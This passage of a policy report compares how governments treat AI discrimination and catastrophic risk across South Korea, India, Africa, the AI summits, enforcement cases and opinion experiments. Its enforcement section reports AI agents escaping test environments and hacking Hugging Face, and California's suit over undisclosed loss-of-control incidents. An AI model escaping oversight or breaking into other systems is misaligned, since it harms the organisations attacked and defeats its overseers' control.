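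The ministry then softened the law through its detailed rules. In Park's account, these rules moved the main protection from "affected persons" to "users", a group that includes companies that deploy someone else's AI. A vendor that sells a screening tool to an employer must now protect the employer, who chose the tool, more than the applicant the tool rejects. Something like this would follow from Wilson's reasoning, because employers and vendors follow such rulemaking closely, while future job applicants don't know it concerns them.

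*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won that financial companies that screen loans with AI they built themselves could argue that they provide loans, not AI, and so have no duties under the Act. They might then not tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and people who don't know this can hardly contest the result. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not claim it was correct.

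The ministry has put off most investigations and fines under the Act until at least January 2027, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Fines will be small even then. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) gives the maximum as 30 million won, or about $20,000, roughly one two-thousandth of the maximum under the EU's Act. South Korea has therefore postponed both sets of duties, whereas the EU postponed its rules on hiring and credit but kept those on models.

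Companies that contact the South Korean ministry's help desk ask most often about transparency, including the labelling of AI-generated content. Of the 461 online questions it had received by September, 212 concerned transparency and 117 concerned what counts as high-impact, according to ETNews' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and India introduced similar rules in February 2026. All three countries have imposed some of their most concrete duties on AI companies in response to deepfakes, although deepfakes are not mainly a problem of discrimination or catastrophe.

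South Korean legislators have proposed amending the AI Basic Act to address both security risks and the treatment of workers. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety, and another, from the small left-wing Progressive Party, would add decisions about workers' postings and tasks to the high-impact list. The government seems to favour the focus on security. In November it decided to rely on the Basic Act and existing laws where it could, and to reserve new laws for gaps such as defence and security, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026).

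### India

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 cover malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, loss of control and threats to national security, among other risks, but don't formally rank them. Their priorities are clearer in their principles, one of which is to put responsible innovation ahead of restraint when other things are equal. Park quotes their conclusion that a separate AI law is unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks", because existing data protection, consumer and criminal law can cover most uses.

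The guidelines also call for an Indian method of assessing risk, based on evidence of harm. This seems to give discrimination priority over loss of control, for which evidence comes mostly from tests abroad, but discrimination in India often follows lines, such as caste, that foreign tests don't cover. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 of 100 upper-caste applicants and 30 of 100 Dalits, who belong to the castes once called "untouchable", and half of each group are women. If the tool treats men and women alike within each caste, an audit by sex would show both passing at a rate of 40%, and would miss that the Dalit pass rate is only 0.6 times the upper-caste rate. An employer that doesn't record caste can't compare those rates, and can infer caste only imperfectly from surnames.

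Unequal access across languages is a different problem. A farmer who speaks Santali may get worse answers from a chatbot than one who speaks Hindi, or no answers at all. The usual remedy for this disparity is more data and cheaper computing power, not a lawsuit, and much of the guidelines is therefore about expanding access to both. An Indian official can thus regard spending on AI infrastructure as work on fairness, which makes India's effort on discrimination hard to compare with that of a country where fairness means enforcing civil rights law.

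### African strategies and speeches

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also examined the AI strategies of 13 countries (12 according to their introduction) and the African Union. They read every document in full and rated its tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to safety. They also rated how specific the plans in the strategies were. They considered sorting the texts with software but judged them too few and too varied.

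All 14 strategies got a "high" rating for development. The ratings for safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Morocco stands out more in its leaders' statements than in its strategy. It was the only government whose statements rated high on safety and the only one to rate below high on development. Nigeria's statements fell to medium on safety and Ethiopia's to low. The Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed one common view when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". However, the ratings are based on only 35 statements from 11 bodies, about three each, so one cautious minister could change a country's result.

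Iluobe and Selvan distinguish proximate risks, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms, from structural ones, such as concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Where African governments discussed safety, they wrote overwhelmingly about proximate risks. This puts biased algorithms ahead of loss of control, as in the American state committee reports. But the two categories correspond only loosely to discrimination and catastrophic risk. Disinformation is a proximate risk that need not involve discrimination, and a country can worry about dependence on American companies without expecting a disaster. The study didn't rate biased algorithms separately, so it doesn't show how much of the attention to safety they received.

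Iluobe and Selvan partly accept that a shortage of money explains the stress on development, but they argue that work on safety shouldn't wait until countries are richer, because disinformation and surveillance are already harming Africans. They also blame technology companies for influencing which issues governments take up. They suggest that the gap between proximate and structural risks exists because biased algorithms and leaked data have identifiable victims and fit into existing regulation, while nobody has a ready-made policy for loss of control. Hung and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the American federal documents.

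### From Seoul to New Delhi

The summits that followed Bletchley brought many of these governments together, and their declarations became broader and vaguer as the number of signatories grew.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks, including help with weapons and models that evade human oversight | General commitments to human rights and inclusion |
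| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Little beyond general references to safety and earlier commitments | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, digital divides |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | General language on secure and trustworthy AI | Wider access to AI, social inclusion |

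At the Seoul summit, ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. Sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds themselves and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. At the New Delhi summit, companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages. That would help expose unequal performance, but it doesn't address how to stop a dangerous model.

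Catastrophic risk lost ground at the summits after Seoul, in large part because the hosts changed. France wanted investment in its AI companies, and India wanted computing power and data for countries that had little of either. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, while the American vice president, J.D. Vance, used the meeting to attack heavy regulation. Discrimination gained less from this shift than might be expected, because the summits focused mostly on growth and access, and neither goal requires employers to treat job applicants fairly.

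The International AI Safety Report dropped bias from its 2026 edition, while the summit declarations stopped discussing loss of control in detail. Bengio and colleagues published that edition shortly before the New Delhi summit, so delegates had an up-to-date review of the evidence on loss of control.

### Why fairness is harder to agree on

Catastrophic risk seems easier to reach an international agreement on. An engineered virus would spread across borders, and every government wants its population to survive. Small countries also have little reason to act alone. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people. If a safety measure costs $20 million and reduces expected losses worldwide by $1 billion, Kenya's share of the benefit is about $7 million, so the measure is worthwhile for Kenya only if other countries help to pay. By contrast, an audit programme that costs $20 million and saves Kenyan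 job applicants $30 million is worth having whatever other countries do. Iluobe and Selvan argue on similar grounds that no country can deal with structural risks alone, yet only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

Governments also disagree about what fairness requires. China's list of protected traits includes occupation, American law focuses largely on race and sex, and France restricts collecting the ethnic data needed for an American-style audit. Even when governments agree on a text, they may disagree about what it means. The United Nations convention on racial discrimination, adopted in 1965, covers discrimination based on "descent". The committee that monitors it has held since 2002 that this includes caste, but India has disputed that interpretation.

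But that convention is binding, and so is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI for countries that ratify it. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention to countries outside Europe, and the United States under Biden was among the first to sign. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect equality and the ban on discrimination, and must assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the convention's duties to public authorities, but for private companies they may take other measures instead. Park notes that Switzerland planned to draft a law by the end of 2026 to implement the convention.

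The convention is of limited use against catastrophic risk. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, it excludes national defence, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. Those are the settings where governments test whether models can help with weapons and where AI agents have escaped from test environments. The research exemption doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, and an agent that broke into a hospital's computers during a test might well meet that condition. No comparable treaty sets out when a government must stop a company from building a system that people may be unable to control.

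## Investigations, penalties and lawsuits

Public authorities have imposed penalties over discriminatory algorithms since at least 2021, but their record on catastrophic risk is much shorter. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that had escaped the company's control, and in early December the European Commission was still deciding whether to open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

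### Discrimination cases

| Case | Legal basis | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch tax authority | Data protection law | Fines of €2.75 million and €3.7 million | Fines imposed in 2021 and 2022; compensation of parents unfinished |
| iTutorGroup (EEOC) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | $365,000, staff training, monitoring for five years | Settled in 2023 |
| Rite Aid (FTC) | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance | Settled in 2023 |
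| Earnest (Massachusetts attorney general) | Consumer protection and fair lending law | $2.5 million, regular tests for bias | Settled in 2025 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (private) | Federal and California discrimination law | None so far | Hearing on 9 March 2027 |

The Dutch case did by far the most damage. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, and often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small error. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory. Its first fine was for this and other misuse of nationality data, and its second was for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The algorithm was only partly to blame. It chose whom to check, but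 officials and a harsh benefits law turned small errors into ruinous debts.

Both fines only moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another. Parents got money through a separate scheme, which politicians set up after a public outcry. It gives each recognised victim at least €30,000. There are more than 40,000 recognised victims, so the minimum payments alone come to about €1.2 billion, over 180 times the two fines combined. A count of penalties would not include these payments.

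The American settlements were much smaller. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for less than $1,900 for each of the more than 200 people it had turned away. The case was easy to prove because someone had written the discrimination into the software as a rule, so it is a poor guide to how the EEOC would fare against a model that had learned a bias from past hiring decisions.

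Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents, and that employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. Rite Aid paid no fine, but it had to destroy the photos and the algorithms developed from them. The FTC treated Rite Aid's lack of safeguards as an unfair practice under Section 5, the same section it now cites when it warns companies about correcting bias.

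Earnest, a student lender, used a model that considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. Two people with the same income and credit record could get different decisions because of how their former classmates had repaid their loans. Massachusetts alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had never tested the model for such effects. Earnest denied breaking the law. The state settled the disparate impact case less than three months after President Trump told federal agencies to avoid such cases.

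### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest case over hiring software is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and in 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday wasn't the employer, but Mobley argues that it is liable as the employers' "agent", and Judge Rita Lin let the claims proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument. If that argument fails, applicants will have to sue employers one at a time.

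In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. She reasoned that common evidence can show whether the system has a disparate impact on older people, however much weight each employer gives to its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. She found the EEOC's longstanding view on this point persuasive, according to HR Dive (2026). Past federal policy therefore still helps private plaintiffs, even though the agency no longer pursues such cases itself. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

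More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which would include everyone eligible and could cover millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse and to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

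- The three features at issue came from two different companies, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that the software scored or ranked them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others had handed over did not include it.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that did not.

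The last argument is weaker than it sounds because most job applications end in rejection or silence, so both groups of employers would produce such reports even if the software doubled the rejection rate for older people. Comparing rejection rates would settle the matter, but that requires knowing applicants' ages. The third argument is therefore the most serious for the plaintiffs, and it shows how a measurable harm can still be hard to prove.

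Private lawsuits also depend on what the plaintiffs' lawyers can afford. In a January 2026 order, Lin (2026) criticised "troubling delays" on the plaintiffs' side and asked whether their lawyers intended to invest enough to finish gathering evidence. A government agency with its own investigators might have moved faster, though the EEOC took more than a year to settle even the simple iTutorGroup case.

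### State attorneys general and California's regulators

Some states are trying to make up for the federal retreat. In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, all Democrats, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and argue that presidents and federal agencies can't change laws that Congress passed. They also argue that a practice's effects can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. The guidance creates no new rights or duties, but it serves as a warning that a company can't safely ignore the effects of its software just because federal agencies do. Colorado, where xAI's lawsuit has put enforcement on hold, did not join the guidance.

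California is tightening its scrutiny of AI hiring tools, and its regulators have made clear that employers remain responsible under existing discrimination law when software makes or heavily influences a hiring decision. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate.

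That is about 1% of all applications and around 200 times the number of people in the iTutorGroup case. The disparity alone doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, but it suggests that the small number of cases so far isn't due to a lack of situations worth investigating.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has one of the most specific laws anywhere on checking hiring software for bias. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it every year. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is usually the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

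The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer must publish a low ratio but doesn't have to fix or drop the tool. The audit can also miss a problem, because an employer that supplies its own data may rely on an audit that pools data from several companies. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. Both companies have a ratio of 0.6, but in the pooled data 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women pass, so the published ratio is 1.0.

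Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

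These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider can't check how it weighs them. Employers also have a motive to reach that conclusion, because anyone who wants to sue can use a low published ratio as evidence.

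New York City did little to find out which employers were breaking its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 report by the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York. The agency responsible for enforcing the law waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. They also found that the agency had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

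Weak penalties don't explain this, since the maximum is $1,500 per violation per day. A year of maximum fines for a single violation would total about $550,000, more than iTutorGroup paid. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which may produce better evidence but does not penalise anyone.

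### California's suit against OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face incident, and he subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry complied with state law, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

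Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after it disclosed the incident. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Legislators wrote neither with AI in mind. An official who wants to act on loss of control may therefore have more existing law to use than the theory about inherited institutions suggests.

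California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from those practices. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if the judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if the judge counted one violation for each of a million Californians misled about safety.

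*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. That could matter for the nuisance claim, because a court can only order a company to end a nuisance that still exists. No court has ruled on any of this, and nuisance cases can be slow. California's case against paint companies over lead in homes began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement.

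At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over different harms, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached users to hurt themselves or others. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes Florida's suit as the first by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A count of "AI safety lawsuits" would include these suits, although they are about product safety.

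### The European Commission's inquiries

In October 2026 the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the same incidents, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

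The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, more than 200 times what Earnest paid in Massachusetts.

The AI Act may not apply. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers were already disputing how far the Act reached when the inquiry became public, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to trials that a developer plans outside the laboratory. Although the agents reached the real world, nobody planned these hacks. The Commission may have a better argument that the incidents are evidence of poor risk assessment, which would breach the Act's duties on systemic risk. That argument might also fail if the model had not yet been released.

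### What the difference in numbers means

Authorities have brought more cases over discrimination than over safety, and they have had much longer to do it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, so a lawyer who sues over a hiring tool can rely on 55 years of decisions about what to prove. Nobody has that kind of guidance on loss of control. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and the Commission had been able to fine developers for less than three months when it wrote to the two companies. However, authorities have responded faster to known safety problems than to known discrimination, where the Dutch parents waited years for anyone to believe them.

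The evidence in the two kinds of case also differs. Discrimination has identifiable victims, but Workday can still dispute whether its software ever scored them. OpenAI admits that its agents hacked Hugging Face, but the extent of the harm is in doubt because the agents accessed five customer datasets and nobody died. California's case rests largely on what a similar failure could do to critical infrastructure, and a judge may hesitate to impose a large penalty for a disaster that didn't happen.

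The safety cases could lead to much larger payments, but they have produced none so far. Among the finished cases, Rite Aid probably faced the most intrusive remedy. It paid no fine but had to stop using the technology.

When serious AI safety incidents are rare, a low number of lawsuits over them is weak evidence that an authority gives safety low priority. Suppose incidents that justify a lawsuit occur at random, once every two years on average. An authority that pursued every one would still bring no cases in about 61% of years, and one that pursued only half would bring none in about 78%, so a single year without cases hardly distinguishes the two. If instead 200 employers a year used unlawfully biased tools, an authority that pursued one in ten would expect to bring 20 cases, and a year with none would be a clear sign that it had stopped enforcing the law.

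In New York City, the comptroller's review suggests that the lack of cases reflects poor enforcement rather than a lack of violations. Nobody has published a similar review of how regulators enforce the frontier laws. If California's figure of more than 80 incidents is right, loss of control during tests is fairly common, and only incidents that harm outsiders are rare. Regulators who learn of loss of control during tests and do nothing would then have a weaker excuse if they cited rarity.

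## Surveys and experiments with voters, legislators and experts

Experiments can partly test whether attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces attention to discrimination. This is hard to learn from laws and lawsuits, because there is no version of recent years without warnings about human extinction to compare them with. In the largest experiments so far, such warnings did little or nothing to reduce ordinary people's concern about present harms. There is less evidence about legislators, who respond to stories, lobbyists and party loyalties as well as to public opinion.

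### The claim that extinction is a distraction

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied within weeks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that a "ghost story" was being used to "hijack attention". A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first diverts "valuable resources and legislative attention" from existing ones.

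Experts voiced this worry before the statement, in interviews conducted for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* before ChatGPT's release. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies, but the industry was divided over such talk. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems.

"Present harms" can mean security risks rather than discrimination. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. The near-term security risks the Lords had in mind were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.

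*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's existing harms into two steps. The warnings would have to make political leaders concentrate on future AI, and that would have to reduce their work on existing harms. Either step could fail. Attention is limited, but the time a legislator spends on extinction might otherwise have gone to an unrelated issue, such as farm subsidies. The warnings might also make people more interested in all of AI's risks, including bias.

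### What alarming headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were from real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

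Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

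| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harms too. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and wasn't reproduced in the larger June experiment. The June result's uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A large fall in concern is therefore unlikely,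 though a small one is still possible.

In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened, even though one of them is the end of humanity. This may be an example of Wiener's "mass numbing", in which concern fails to grow with the number of victims. The rating scale may also have contributed, because someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 can give extinction no more than a 10.

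These ratings are also a limited test of distraction because participants could give both harms a 9, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Participants also answered right after reading a few texts, whereas the critics were worried about years of news coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

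Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, praised the experiments and said he had been wrong. He thought that neither individuals nor the advocacy groups that influence policy had been distracted. In his view, safety campaigners and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts, despite their reluctance to work together.

### From public concern to government attention

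Public concern and government attention can change independently. Voters may care about biased hiring software while their legislators spend the session on data centres. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals, but considers the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulation unresolved. It also cites an opposing argument from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

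Politicians follow the public to some extent. State legislators respond strongly to the issues that people in their state discuss and reliably to debates in Congress, but less to regional media, according to PoliSciData's summary of research on state politics in general. In the United States, public discussion of AI has tended to come before attention from federal policymakers. But this influence appeared only when the public discussed AI's economic side, and public discussion had no special effect on how much policymakers talked about ethics. If this pattern holds, public concern about bias could stay high for years without much effect on federal policymakers.

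Grunewald (2023), cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at policy, funding and internet searches for signs that concern about catastrophic AI risk had distracted from AI's present harms, and found little. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous models. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant.

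The search data were more mixed. A rise of one standard deviation in Google searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.2 in searches for "algorithmic bias", though the confidence interval included zero. It was also associated with a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics" and 0.3 in searches for "copyright", and neither interval included zero. These estimates control for general interest in AI, but Grunewald admits that the model probably leaves out other influences on both kinds of search.

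Grunewald acknowledged that the other evidence was weak too. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so grants made in August 2023 may reflect priorities from before the warnings. Nobody knows how much the League would have received without the warnings. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, but the figures are easy to check.

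Later legislation gives mixed support to the claim that concern about catastrophe distracts governments from discrimination. Colorado and Illinois both passed laws on AI discrimination in 2024, after a year of warnings about extinction. Federal work on discrimination shrank in 2025, but under a president who also cancelled the reporting rules for large models, so a shift of attention to catastrophe is a poor explanation. The evidence for the claim is stronger where the two harms had to share a single list or remit. The EU's Code of Practice made discrimination an optional risk to consider and kept loss of control compulsory, and Britain's institute dropped bias but not loss of control. However, the British government justified its decision by citing crime and national security, and had little need to invoke extinction.

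Some people who worry about extinction complain, conversely, that the word "safety" became associated with work on bias, which made the Trump administration and many members of Congress suspicious of it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remarks about censorship when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute give this some support.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Purdue University political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff describe an experiment in which they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and the rest received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded whether anyone in each office clicked on the fact sheet or story, or registered for or attended a webinar.

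Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the background email and worked as well as expert information, according to the researchers' account on The Living Library, a website about governance. The increase is relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, about 130 would have responded to a story. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and an assistant may have been the one who clicked.

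One story was about competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Stories about discrimination can have a named victim, which should help them reach legislators who won't read a table of selection rates. When the researchers sent their emails, a story about loss of control would have been largely fictional, but the agents that escaped in 2026 are a real example. If stories work as well as expert information, those incidents may have influenced legislators more than years of technical papers did.

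### How AI bills become partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), asked why some AI bills pass with votes from both parties while others divide the parties. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey. Only 129 offices (1.8%) took part. They came from 44 states, not including California or Texas, and 65% of the respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

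Democrats and Republicans agreed on some general points. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the one that these would be easy to address. Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating AI without waiting. But the sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the six-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, and the survey could have missed a considerable difference between the parties.

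Other differences were too large to dismiss in this way. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. More Democrats than Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits when police use AI (51% and 18%) and when armies use autonomous weapons (65% and 29%). Of the reported results, those on weapons are the closest to catastrophic risk. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had any reason to think about losing control of AI.

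Jacobson and colleagues then studied AI laws in three states by reading the votes and following the hearings.

| Law | Main topic of debate | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Bias at first, then transparency | Public access to documents about the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019, AI analysis of video interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice to applicants and their consent | Bipartisan |
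| Illinois, 2021, amendment to the 2019 law | Racial bias | Reports on the race of applicants and hires | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, including bias | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Republicans split |

They identified four "partisan triggers", each of which can turn an AI bill into a fight between the parties:

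- **How people define the problem.** Legislators from both parties objected to software that nobody could inspect. When the debate turned to racial fairness, they fell back on positions they already held.
- **Which policy tool a bill uses.** Notice and consent attracted Republican votes in Illinois, but some Republicans considered even a reporting requirement too great a burden on small businesses.
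- **Who takes part.** In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it.
- **Which policy subsystem the bill belongs to.** A subsystem consists of the officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with a subject, such as insurance or schools. A bill on AI in policing can inherit the old quarrels about policing.

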